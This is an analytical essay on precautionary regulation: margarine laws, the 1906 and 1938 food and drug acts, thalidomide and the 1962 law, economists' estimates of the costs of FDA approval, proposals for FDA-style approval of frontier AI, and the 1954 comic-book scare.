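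Most chemists who had studied margarine thought it was harmless. Henry Morton of the Stevens Institute of Technology told a Senate committee in 1886 that he had spent up to a week at a time in the factories. He said makers had to use very fresh fat, because even slightly tainted fat turned so foul during processing that nobody could eat it. Charles Chandler, who led New York's health department, said the finished margarine and butter were practically the same, and that he knew of no reputable chemist who had spoken against margarine.

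This testimony appears in *A Treatise on Butterine, Butter and Its Diseases*, a pamphlet by the Chicago margarine maker Braun & Fitts, which also claimed that 80% of butter was unfit to eat. Some of Morton's claims were doubtful too. He said the process killed any germs by heating the fat almost to boiling, but the original recipe, as McAlpine describes it, called for heating the fat to only 113°F, which would not reliably kill them.

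Morton had better grounds for saying that butter was more likely than margarine to carry tuberculosis, since nobody heated the milk. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, note that tuberculosis in cattle was a growing threat to human health, and that federal rules on it began only in 1913. Congress had taxed margarine 27 years earlier.

### The complaint about fraud

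The dairymen's other complaint was much stronger. Shopkeepers knowingly bought margarine and sold it as butter. One New York grocer told McAlpine that a boarding-house keeper had asked him to write "butter" on her bill, in case her lodgers complained about the taste. Another dealer doubted that one customer in a hundred would buy margarine if he told them what it was.

Butter makers lost sales to this fraud, and so did honest grocers, because customers who could not tell butter from margarine sometimes stopped buying either. But the complaint justified only a rule that sellers call margarine by its name. One grocer who refused to stock margarine said he thought the original product wholesome and would not object to its sale under an honest label. The New York Retail Grocers' Union wanted margarine to be a different colour from butter, which would have protected people who never saw the label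 on the tub.

New York's criminal code already made it an offence to sell imitation food without saying so. Enforcement was slow because an inspector had to buy a sample and a chemist had to test it. The lawyer for the state's dairy commissioner could cite only two convictions under the latest margarine law, with 37 cases pending. Massachusetts seems to have done better. A Boston health official told senators that sellers there mostly obeyed the law on naming margarine, according to *Oleo Under Many Masks*, a newspaper report of June 1886.

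### Powell's two packages

By the mid-1880s, 17 states regulated margarine's packaging and labelling and seven banned it, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*. Pennsylvania tried labelling laws in 1878 and 1883, then banned margarine from July 1885.

Nine days after the ban began, a Harrisburg grocer named Powell sold two packages marked "Oleomargarine Butter" in half-inch letters. The buyer knew what they were. At his trial, Powell offered a professor's testimony that the margarine was clean and as wholesome as butter, but the judge excluded it as irrelevant and fined him $100.

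The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1888 in *Powell v. Pennsylvania*. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that even if Powell's packages were wholesome, most margarine might be harmful, and that the Court had to assume it was. He left the legislature to decide whether the danger called for a ban or only inspection. This is a defensible view of a judge's job, but it means the decision is not evidence that margarine was dangerous, since neither court weighed the chemistry.

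Justice Stephen Field dissented, saying that the state should have been grateful for a cheap and nutritious new food. He quoted New York's highest court, which had struck down a very similar ban in *People v. Marx*. The New York judges wrote that under such a law, people who couldn't afford butter "must eat their bread unbuttered". They also asked what would stop margarine makers from banning butter if those makers ever controlled the legislature.

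Pennsylvania later defended its ban with an argument close to the strong precautionary principle. In *Schollenberger v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (1898), its lawyers argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that each state may decide for itself whether a newly invented food is wholesome. The Court held that the state could not use the ban to keep out margarine shipped from other states in its original packages.

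### Two cents, then ten

Dairy farmers petitioned Congress for a tax of ten cents a pound on margarine, which would have nearly doubled the wholesale price of about 11½ cents. In resolutions printed in the Congressional Record, Pittsburgh trade unions protested that the tax would make a cheap and wholesome food more expensive. One congressman proposed a tax on chicken incubators to protect the American hen.

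Congress settled on a tax of two cents a pound. The Act of 1886 also required makers to stamp and mark their packages, and charged yearly fees of $600 for manufacturers, $480 for wholesalers and $48 for retailers. For small shops, the fee mattered more than the tax. A grocer who sold 1,000 pounds a year paid almost five cents a pound in fees.

President Grover Cleveland signed the bill although he doubted the government needed the money. In his message, which a Utah newspaper printed, he said he would have felt bound to veto a tax meant to destroy one industry for another's benefit, but he thought this one would destroy only fraud. Despite the talk of margarine as cheap food for the poor, he wrote, "hardly a pound ever entered a poor man's door under its real name". Cleveland was probably right that fraud was common, but that is a reason for the bill's stamps and inspectors, not for its tax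 of two cents a pound.

The tax was also too small to stop the fraud. At the prices McAlpine reports, a shopkeeper could buy margarine for 11½ cents and sell it as butter for at least 25, a margin of 13½ cents before the tax and 11½ after it. In 1901 a Senate committee complained in *Oleomargarine and Other Imitation Dairy Products* that many people were still paying butter prices for margarine.

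In 1902 Congress changed the tax to ten cents a pound on margarine coloured like butter and a quarter of a cent on the rest. This was better aimed, because at the 1886 prices it would have cut the dishonest shopkeeper's margin to 3½ cents, and it made plain margarine cheaper. The Senate committee argued that if margarine was as good as its makers claimed, people would buy it in its natural colour. The bill's December 1900 text, in the Congressional Record (1901), also put margarine from other states under state law, but it gave states no new power to ban uncoloured margarine that sellers identified honestly.

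But the higher tax also fell on honest sellers of yellow margarine. If the maker passed on the whole tax, a family that ate a pound a week would have paid $5.20 a year in tax. Chandler had told the Senate that butter makers often added colour too, so the rule taxed one industry for a trick that both were using.

Harry Truman signed the repeal of the federal margarine taxes on March 16, 1950. American Heritage's *Time Machine* calls them a fair-trade rule that had degenerated into "simple protectionism". They had lasted 64 years, long after shoppers stopped needing a tax to know what was in the package.

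Both sides still cite margarine. *Spilled Milk*, from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, uses the court cases as examples of an old industry beating a cheaper rival with judges' help. The National Milk Producers Federation, which represents dairy farmers, stresses that margarine makers deliberately blurred the difference from butter. Both accounts are largely correct, but *Reason*'s is the better criticism of the bans and the tax, while the Federation's supports the labels.

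### Opium without a label

By 1900 there was good evidence that American food was often not what sellers claimed. Government chemists had found watered milk, cottonseed oil in "pure" lard, and undisclosed glucose and preservatives in canned goods. There was much less evidence that this food was making people ill. Law and Libecap find little sign of widespread poisoning from processed food, and report that doctors and scientists disagreed before Congress about preservatives such as borax.

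Patent medicines were more dangerous. These were branded remedies that anyone could buy, usually with a secret formula. Many contained alcohol or opiates, and a buyer might not know it. In the autumn of 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams described them in *Collier's* magazine and estimated that Americans would spend $75 million on them that year.

Much of the press had a reason to keep quiet about patent medicines, which were among the largest sources of newspaper advertising. Newspapers that depended on this advertising lobbied against regulation. In November 1905 *Collier's* published an article by Mark Sullivan about how medicine companies used their influence over newspapers to defeat state laws. A lawmaker who judged the danger by newspaper alarm would therefore have thought it small for years, then suddenly large, although the medicines had not changed.

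Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) added to the pressure by describing spoiled sausage and filthy floors in Chicago's meat-packing plants, though Sinclair had mainly wanted readers to care about the workers. Congress responded with a separate Meat Inspection Act.

The Pure Food and Drug Act, signed on June 30, 1906, made it illegal to ship adulterated or misbranded food and medicine across state lines. Medicine labels had to declare alcohol, opium, morphine, cocaine and several other drugs. Companies could still sell medicines containing these drugs, and they did not have to test their products first. Congress first required evidence of safety in 1938 and of effectiveness in 1962.

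### Dinner with borax

The Act's leading advocate was Harvey Wiley, who ran the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry. In 1902 he began feeding preservatives to young government employees in the department's basement, and a *Washington Post* reporter named the group the "Poison Squad".

The volunteers worked in teams of twelve. According to the FDA, which Wiley's bureau became, they ate substances including borax, salicylic acid, formaldehyde, sodium benzoate and copper salts. Accounts of the design differ. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *Dr. Harvey “Old Borax” Wiley and His Poison Squad* reports that six men ate clean food while six ate food with the preservative, and that the groups swapped every two weeks. American Heritage describes a trial in which six men received boracic acid and the other six borax, which would have left nobody on clean food for comparison. Mental Floss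 reports that Wiley raised the doses until men complained of symptoms such as vomiting or dizziness, then excused them until they recovered.

Wiley concluded that borax upset appetite and digestion, and the reported symptoms included nausea and something like influenza. The trials were an improvement on asking experts for their opinion, but they had serious weaknesses:

- Raising the dose until somebody is sick shows that the substance can do harm, but not that the amount in ordinary food does.
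- The men knew that they might be eating poison, which makes a complaint of stomach ache hard to interpret.
- Twelve people are too few to find an uncommon reaction. If a preservative made one person in 20 seriously ill, there would be a 54% chance that none of the twelve reacted.
- Healthy young men may tolerate things that would hurt a child or an invalid.

So the trials could have either exaggerated the danger or missed it. The chemist Ira Remsen later led an attempt to reproduce them and questioned some of Wiley's conclusions. The American Council on Science and Health, a group that often disputes health scares, dismisses Wiley's data as a "hodgepodge of subjective commentary". This criticism is harsh but partly fair. The trials' main effect was probably on public opinion, and they helped to pass a law that gave Wiley's own bureau more power.

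### Who the 1906 Act served

Economic historians have proposed three explanations for laws like this one. Reformers may have wanted to protect consumers who could not judge what they were buying, businesses may have wanted to hurt their rivals, or officials and journalists may have stirred up fear to gain power and readers. Law and Libecap tested these explanations against two Senate votes, a 1903 vote on whether to consider a similar bill and the 1906 vote on the Act itself. In their data, 32% of senators voted yes in 1903 and 71% in 1906.

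Distillers of "straight" whiskey wanted a law that would embarrass the makers of cheaper blends. Other things equal, senators from their states were about 40 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill in both 1903 and 1906. In 1903, senators from states with blenders or large patent-medicine industries were less likely to support it, and the strength of temperance groups, a stand-in for consumer reformers, made no clear difference. By 1906, temperance groups had a clear effect and the opposing industries no longer did.

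Law and Libecap take this as a sign that the *Collier's* articles and *The Jungle* ended the deadlock. This is plausible, but they infer the influence of the press from the timing of events. By then, Theodore Roosevelt was also pressing Republicans to support the Act. The estimates for the temperance groups are also so imprecise that chance might explain the change between the two votes.

The businesses that lobbied for the Act got what they wanted only while Wiley ran the bureau. He favoured straight whiskey and preservative-free food, but his successors had few ties to those businesses. The bureau helped many manufacturers improve their food but was much less successful with patent medicines, especially after a 1912 amendment required it to prove that a company had made false claims about a cure with intent to defraud. The people who had demanded the law because of those medicines got less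 protection than they expected.

### Telling a hazard from a scare

A lawmaker could not have distinguished margarine from patent medicines by looking for lobbying, because competitors opposed both. Dairy farmers wanted margarine off the market, and the American Medical Association campaigned against patent medicines, which competed with doctors. Deception was not a reliable sign of danger either. Shopkeepers hid that they were selling margarine because customers preferred butter, and medicine makers hid the opium in their products for commercial reasons, but only the opium could cause addiction or a fatal overdose.

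Chemical analysis was much more useful. One analysis that New York's prosecutors used against a margarine seller found 87% fat, 8% water, and some salt and curd. None of this was alarming, even though the evidence came from the prosecution. The analysis did not identify the animal the fat came from or rule out disease, so a careful lawmaker would also have wanted surprise inspections and microscope tests. In the medicines, chemists found drugs whose dangers doctors already knew, such as morphine, so nobody had to run a new experiment to estimate p and H for a hidden dose.

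Lawmakers could also have asked for evidence that margarine had made people ill. Braun & Fitts alone made nearly nine million pounds of it in a year, so if it were acutely poisonous, its many opponents should have been able to find some patients. Looking for victims works poorly for slow or subtle harms, so it could not settle the argument about borax. That question required larger trials at ordinary doses, with some volunteers eating borax-free food throughout and nobody knowing who was in which group.

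Lawmakers did not have to wait for those trials before requiring labels. In the rule p × e × H > C, C is very small for printing the word "borax" on a can, so even a modest chance of harm could justify the requirement if customers knew enough to act on the label. A ban on margarine needed far stronger evidence because it took a cheap food away from people who knew what they were buying.

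## Drug approval in the United States after two disasters

The 1906 Act did not require companies to test whether a medicine was poisonous. Congress added that requirement in 1938, after an untested medicine killed about a hundred people. In 1962, after thalidomide had injured thousands of children abroad, Congress also required companies to show that their drugs worked. Supporters of early regulation have no stronger precedent in consumer law than drug approval. Economists have also measured its drawbacks better than those of any other such precedent, and some critics think it has killed more people than it has saved.

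### A raspberry-flavoured poison

In the 1930s doctors prescribed sulfanilamide for streptococcal infections, and patients took it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937, according to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

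Nobody had tested the elixir for toxicity, and no law required it. Medical journals had already reported that one of its ingredients, diethylene glycol, could destroy the kidneys, and a few simple animal experiments would have confirmed this. The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, and many of the children had only had sore throats.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. One inspector took a bottle from a patient's grave, where the family had left it according to custom. The searchers recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. If people had drunk the recovered gallons and died at the same rate, more than 4,000 would have died.

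The FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the seizures would have had no legal basis. The company's owner said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." His company had not run a cheap test on the medicine, despite the prospect of lawsuits and a ruined reputation.

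This is a very easy case for the rule p × e × H > C. Patients already had the tablets, so delaying the liquid would only have inconvenienced them. Even if only one new medicine in a hundred were as deadly as the elixir, testing them all would save an average of one life per medicine, and each test would take some laboratory animals and a few weeks.

Congress had been arguing for years about how to replace the 1906 Act. The deaths ended the deadlock, and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This was a fairly light form of premarket approval. A drug became legal automatically if the FDA did nothing for sixty days, according to the Science History Institute's *The Woman Who Turned Back a Plague of Old Testament Proportions*.

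### What Frances Kelsey knew

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, a history of the drug, companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. In September 1960, the American firm Merrell applied to sell it in the United States, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist at the FDA.

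Kelsey found testimonials where she expected clinical data. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, called one section "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. He also noticed a claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, which is true of no other substance. In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in the hands and feet of patients taking the drug. She thought a simple sleeping pill should not do that, according to *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), from the Washington broadcaster WETA. Merrell complained about the delay and sent more studies, which Kelsey also rejected.

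About a year after the application, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug affected thousands of babies, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. It never went on sale in the United States, although some American doctors had received it for experimental use.

Kelsey deserves her fame, but she had been worried about weak evidence and nerve damage, not the birth defects that thalidomide turned out to cause. More animal testing might not have revealed that danger either. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, published in January 2026, points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most widely used laboratory animals. Americans learned of the danger because women in other countries had taken the drug. In Gans's terms, those countries did the learning by doing while the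 United States waited. Thalidomide is therefore good evidence for caution in a country that can learn from what happens elsewhere, but weaker evidence for a delay that every country adopts at once.

### A law about something else

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on a different complaint, that companies charged high prices for new drugs and exaggerated what they could do. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, describes how his bill lacked support until the thalidomide story broke. Congress then took out most of the provisions on price competition and passed the rest in October 1962. The new law made three main changes:

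- Companies had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe.
- The FDA no longer had a deadline, so if it did nothing, the drug stayed off the market.
- The FDA gained control over how companies tested drugs on people.

The rules on testing addressed a problem that thalidomide had exposed, since American patients had been given the drug in lightly regulated experiments, but the effectiveness requirement did not. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative and against nausea, so it might have passed a test of effectiveness, and the FDA had already kept it off the market under the 1938 law. A separate reason to require proof of effectiveness is that a useless drug does harm when somebody takes it instead of one that works.

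*Path dependency* calls the 1938 and 1962 laws "prime examples of crisis-driven regulatory panic". This is partly fair to the 1962 law, because Congress used one disaster to solve a different problem, but unfair to the 1938 law, because the poison was real, the deaths were easy to count, and the test Congress required would have detected it.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) was the first serious attempt to measure the drawbacks of the 1962 law. Peltzman counted drugs containing a chemical that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 of these a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

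Peltzman estimated how much of the fall was due to the law by building a model of drug introductions before 1962. The model predicted the number of new drugs each year from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It implied that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the old pattern had continued. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

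Peltzman next estimated the value of the missing drugs, since losing useless ones would do no harm. From prescription sales and prices, he worked out how much more buyers would have been willing to pay for new drugs than they did pay. By this measure, one year's new drugs were worth about $52 million a year to buyers before the law and about $10 million a year after it. Since a good drug keeps its value for a long time, he added up the future losses, discounted at 10% a year, and got about $420 million for every year the law was in force.

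Peltzman weighed this against the money that the law saved people from wasting. If doctors before 1962 had been believing exaggerated claims, they should have stopped prescribing the bad drugs as they gained experience with them. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 made up 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after launch. Peltzman concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. In the end, he estimated that the law cost buyers the same amount as a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs, or $250–500 million a year.

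Milton Friedman publicized the findings in *Newsweek*. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman, described the loss as one of preventable "sickness and death". The 1973 article, however, measured what buyers would have paid and did not count deaths.

### How well the estimate holds up

The number of new drugs had started falling before the law. Companies introduced 63 in 1959 and only 27 in the year before the law could have had any effect. Peltzman's model accounts for that earlier fall, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data. A comparison with Britain gives some independent support for a large effect. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but in 1966–71 only 0.52 times as many. If American introductions would otherwise have kept pace with Britain's, the law cut them by about 54%, compared with 66% in Peltzman's model for the same years.

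The dollar figure is much less certain. It depends on how strongly sales respond to price, and Peltzman's two estimates of this differ about tenfold. He used their midpoint. Under his formula, one estimate would reduce the $420 million to about $230 million, and the other would raise it to about $2.6 billion.

A more basic problem is the assumption that doctors learn from experience which drugs work. Most sore throats get better whatever the patient takes, so a doctor who prescribes a useless remedy will see many recoveries and may keep prescribing it. Steady sales would then show only that doctors were satisfied. Reason magazine, which admired the study, predicted that the FDA's defenders would question whether consumers can judge effectiveness, and that objection would be correct. Researchers run controlled trials because effectiveness is so hard to judge from experience.

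Peltzman checked his result against expert opinion. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from just before the law as doubtful (20%), and 9 of 94 from after it (about 10%). He did not accept this as a real improvement because there was roughly a 7% probability of seeing such a difference by chance. That standard is reasonable for announcing a discovery, but failing to meet it is a poor reason to assume that the law had no effect. He had a better argument, which was that even on pessimistic assumptions, the money saved on doubtful drugs was well below the value of the good drugs that people lost.

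The article also left out safety. Peltzman covered disasters like thalidomide in a longer study, where he concluded that including unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the law look worse. But disasters are rare, so any estimate of their average harm depends on a few cases. An advocate of precaution could accept everything in the 1973 article and still think the law worthwhile as insurance.

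### The drug lag

By the mid-1970s critics were calling the slowdown in new American medicines the "drug lag." According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, developing a drug cost $24 million by 1976, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s. Development time had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade. These figures show how C can grow after a law passes, as officials ask for more evidence and companies learn to provide it.

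*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) combines the comparisons over time and between countries with a third, between approved and "off-label" uses. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has never evaluated, and they often do. The critics infer that doctors do not need official proof that a drug is effective. Off-label prescribing is decent evidence that the FDA need not approve every use of a drug. But these drugs have all passed the FDA's safety tests and been shown to work for at least one purpose, so we can infer little from them about what companies would sell if they needed no approval.

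More recent experience suggests that faster approval can be very valuable. After the government made it easier in 2017 to bring generic drugs to market, more manufacturers entered and prices fell. The savings outweighed the harm from companies having less incentive to invent new drugs. Faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had far larger net benefits, because it improved health and helped the whole economy. In both cases, companies still had to submit evidence. The downside of premarket approval therefore depends heavily on how quickly the regulator works.

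### The invisible graveyard

Regulators have a reason to work slowly. When the FDA approves a bad drug, reporters can find the victims and name the officials responsible, but when it delays a good one, people die of the disease they already had, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market group, says these people lie in an "invisible graveyard". England's licensers of books had a similar incentive to work slowly.

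Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of saving 500 lives a year and a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people before anyone withdraws it. Another year of testing would show which is true. The test would prevent an average of 100 deaths from the drug, but the delay would cause an average of 450 deaths from the disease. The FDA should approve the drug now. But an official who gives an unseen death from the delay less than about a fifth of the weight of a visible death from the drug will order the test.

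Drug companies and patients can push officials in the opposite direction. Merrell lost sales every month that Kelsey delayed approval, and its representative told her so. Patients with a fatal illness can also lobby for early access. So we can't tell how cautious the FDA is overall from the bias in officials' incentives alone. That requires comparing its standards with the ones it would use if it counted both kinds of victim equally.

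### How often to approve a useless drug

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) made that comparison in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, starting with the pass mark in a clinical trial. In a typical trial, half the patients take the drug and the other half take a placebo or the existing treatment. Statisticians turn the difference between the two groups into a score that averages zero for a useless drug. Luck can push that score up, so the usual pass mark is 1.96, which a useless drug reaches only 2.5% of the time.

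The usual rule is the same for every disease. The economists instead choose the pass mark and the size of the trial that minimize the total expected harm, which has four parts:

- side effects in trial patients who take a useless drug;
- side effects in everyone else who takes it, if the FDA approves it by mistake;
- illness that a working drug would have prevented if the trial had been shorter;
- illness that a working drug would have prevented if the FDA had not rejected it by mistake.

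The first two count only if the drug is useless and the last two only if it works, so the calculation weights each pair by its probability. The authors assume that the two probabilities are equal. The best pass mark is then

pass mark = D/2 − ln(R)/D

Here D is the average score of a working drug in a trial of that size. R is the harm per patient of rejecting a working drug, divided by the harm per patient of approving a useless one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, R is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the pass mark is halfway between the average scores of a useless drug and a working one. If rejecting a working drug is more harmful, the pass mark drops.

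Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) give the detailed figures in a working paper with the same title. They score a disease's severity from 0 to 1 by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Side effects score 0.07 for every drug. For pancreatic cancer, R is therefore about 10, and D is 2.83 in the best trial. Half of D is about 1.42, and subtracting about 0.82 for the logarithm leaves a pass mark of roughly 0.6.

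| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm of wrong rejection relative to wrong approval (R) | about 10 | about 0.7 |
| Patients in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Pass mark | 0.59 | 2.25 |
| Chance that a useless drug passes | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Chance that a working drug passes | 98.8% | 98.2% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore far too strict for the first disease and somewhat too lenient for the second. (Prostate cancer can of course be deadly. Its low score is an average over many men who live with it for years.)

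FEE cites the working paper to support its view that the FDA is "far too conservative", but the paper's figures only partly support this. By those figures, the FDA's usual standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases studied and too lenient for the other five. Those five include diabetes, breast cancer and chronic lung disease, and together account for about three-quarters of all the cases.

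The results also depend on the assumed 50% chance that a drug works. If the chance is 60%, the best pass mark for pancreatic cancer lets through 51.2% of useless drugs. If it is 30% and the trial stays the same size, the formula gives about 18%. Companies would also respond to an easier test. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. If useless drugs pass 2.5% of the time, a company with one can expect $25 million from a trial, which is less than the trial costs, so it will not run one. If they pass 27.9% of the time, it can expect $279 million. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies this problem, using drug companies' costs, profits and attitudes to risk to estimate how many approvals are mistakes. A lower pass mark may still be right for pancreatic cancer, but it should probably not be as low as the one in the table.

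Someone also has to decide how bad each mistake is. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients advise on this while the FDA keeps the final decision. In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. According to a passage quoted in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the guidance mainly covers using these methods to reach a trial's main conclusion. The methods could give the FDA better estimates of whether a drug works, but the agency would still have to decide how sure it needs to be before approving a drug for dying patients.

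### An FDA for AI?

Several writers want to require government approval for advanced AI systems before release, as for drugs. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives two reasons. Drug companies had little motive to study how their products worked until they needed evidence to sell them, and the same may be true of AI developers. Needing approval to sell also gives a company a strong motive to obey, whereas a rich technology company can treat a fine as a business expense. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal, would require approval for all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

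The elixir case supports the first reason well, because the missing evidence would have been easy to get and nobody had collected it. But *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) identifies several reasons why drug approval would suit AI poorly if copied without changes.

One difficulty is that an AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug is a fixed chemical with a dose and a stated use, while a developer can change a model after release and customers can use it for almost anything. Merlin Stein, who worked on an Ada Lovelace Institute report about FDA-style oversight, told Tech Policy Press in *An FDA for AI?* that "frontier AI" is hard to define because the frontier keeps moving. Regulators would have to decide how much a model could change before it needed a new approval.

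Also, nobody knows how to estimate the probability of some of the possible harms. Isakov and colleagues could calculate a pass mark because they had figures for both mistakes from public health records. No such records exist for a disaster that has never happened, and a trial with a thousand users would be unlikely to reveal a danger that appears only when someone misuses a model. A regulator could still test for particular abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, but it would have to choose the pass mark largely by judgment.

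Carpenter and Ezell also note that harm from AI may spread. A patient dying of pancreatic cancer can reasonably accept a risky drug because the patient bears most of the risk, but someone who uses a dangerous model cannot accept the risk for everyone else. This difference is a reason to be stricter with AI than with drugs, even though it makes the drug system a poor template.

Opponents emphasize the cost of delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a general-purpose model could slow progress across the economy, including medical research, and that large companies would cope with approval much better than start-ups. The first point is strong, though a widely useful model may also be dangerous in many settings, so H may grow along with C. The second is plausible, but the evidence from drug approval is mixed. Peltzman found that the 1962 law had not hurt drug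 producers, but he thought it hard to explain as a scheme to protect them from competition.

In July 2026 the Cato Institute argued that the United States had already created something like an FDA for AI without announcing it, and complained that nobody knew what would make a model safe enough to release. Drug companies, by contrast, know the usual standard for approval before they start a trial.

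Anyone who wants to copy drug approval should say which version. A rule modelled on the 1938 law would require developers to submit evidence about specified dangers, and would let them release a model if the regulator raised no objection within sixty days. A rule modelled on the 1962 law would also require them to prove that the model was useful and to wait for approval, with no deadline for the regulator. The 1938 version would be much less burdensome, but it would work best against dangers that somebody already knew how to test for, like the elixir's, and could easily miss one like thalidomide's.

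## The comic-book scare of 1954

Five years before Senator Estes Kefauver opened his hearings on drug prices, he helped investigate whether comic books were turning children into criminals. This was much harder to test than the safety of a medicine, because nobody could easily separate the effect of comic books from that of everything else in a child's life.

Opponents of regulation often cite the comic-book scare. Dickinson thinks it "perfectly illustrates" how societies react to new media. Corn-Revere (2011), in *Moral Panics, the First Amendment, and the Limits of Social Science*, places it in a series of "censorship crusades" from dime novels to video games.

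### What Wertham claimed

Average monthly circulation of comic books rose from 17 million in 1940 to 68 million in 1953, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955). Most cost ten cents. About a fifth of the output dealt with crime and horror. Some of these stories were gruesome. In one, a husband kills his wife with an axe, and the captions describe what the pictures leave out. Americans were also worried about crime. DocsTeach's *Batman, No. 90* cites a *Newsweek* report that the crime rate had risen by 33.4% since 1940, largely because of teenagers.

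Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who ran a free clinic in Harlem, argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) that comics gave children criminal ideas, taught them techniques and made them readier to give in to temptation. His claim in the book that comics were "contributing factors to many children's maladjustment" was fairly modest. He went much further in Senate testimony, saying that while the crime-comic industry existed in its present form "there are no secure homes".

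Wertham also defined a crime comic very broadly. The library scholar Carol Tilley, writing for Boing Boing (2013), explains that a comic counted if cartoon animals hit each other on the head or a cowboy bled in a fight. The definition covered almost all of the 600 or more titles on sale, including *Superman*. Wertham opposed outright censorship but wanted the government to restrict sales to younger children.

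Wertham's book opens with an argument for precaution. He thought adults should protect children the way a good gardener protects a field, by spraying all of it after finding a pest on one plant. The comparison assumes that adults have already identified what is harming children.

Wertham's first long example shows how difficult that was. In July 1950 a stray bullet killed a man watching baseball at the Polo Grounds in New York, and a judge sent a 14-year-old named Willie to a reformatory. Willie had been a patient at Wertham's clinic and loved comics full of shootings and advertisements for guns. But his parents had also separated when he was a baby, he had struggled after changing schools, and police found two rifles and a target pistol in his apartment and on the roof. Wertham acknowledged that many factors were at work and asked which had been decisive, but one boy's history is not enough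 to determine that.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether comics affected delinquency, Wertham needed to compare delinquents with similar children who had stayed out of trouble. He said he had, but the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that he had not described the groups or published the statistics. It also cited Frederic Thrasher, a professor who had complained in 1949 that Wertham relied on selected extreme cases. Thrasher thought nobody had acceptable evidence either way.

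The comparison with other children matters because more than 90% of children read comics, according to market surveys. Even if comics had no effect, a psychiatrist who saw 100 delinquents should expect about 90 of them to be comic-book readers. Comparing readers with non-readers would not have helped much, since children who read no comics were so unusual that they probably differed in other ways. A useful study would have compared heavy and light readers of crime comics and followed both for years. The senators wanted this kind of long-term research but thought it too expensive for individual investigators.

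### What Tilley found

Wertham's papers were closed to almost all researchers until 2010. Tilley went to the Library of Congress to look for letters from librarians, and noticed that the children's words in the book did not match the case notes. In an article published in 2012, which SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes, she concluded that Wertham had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence". The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.’d comic book industry* gives several examples:

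- Wertham presented a 13-year-old boy, on probation for sexually abusing another boy, as a devotee of *Batman*. The notes say that he preferred *Superman* and war comics, and that the other boy had previously assaulted him.
- Carlisle, a 15-year-old in a gang, said that one comic was instructive about burglaries and hold-ups. In the book, his remarks come from five different boys. Wertham left out Carlisle's comment on learning about robbery from films: "Movies help a lot."
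- Wertham blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old girl named Dorothy. He did not mention that she belonged to a gang, had a reading disability and had run away from home, or that he had never met her.

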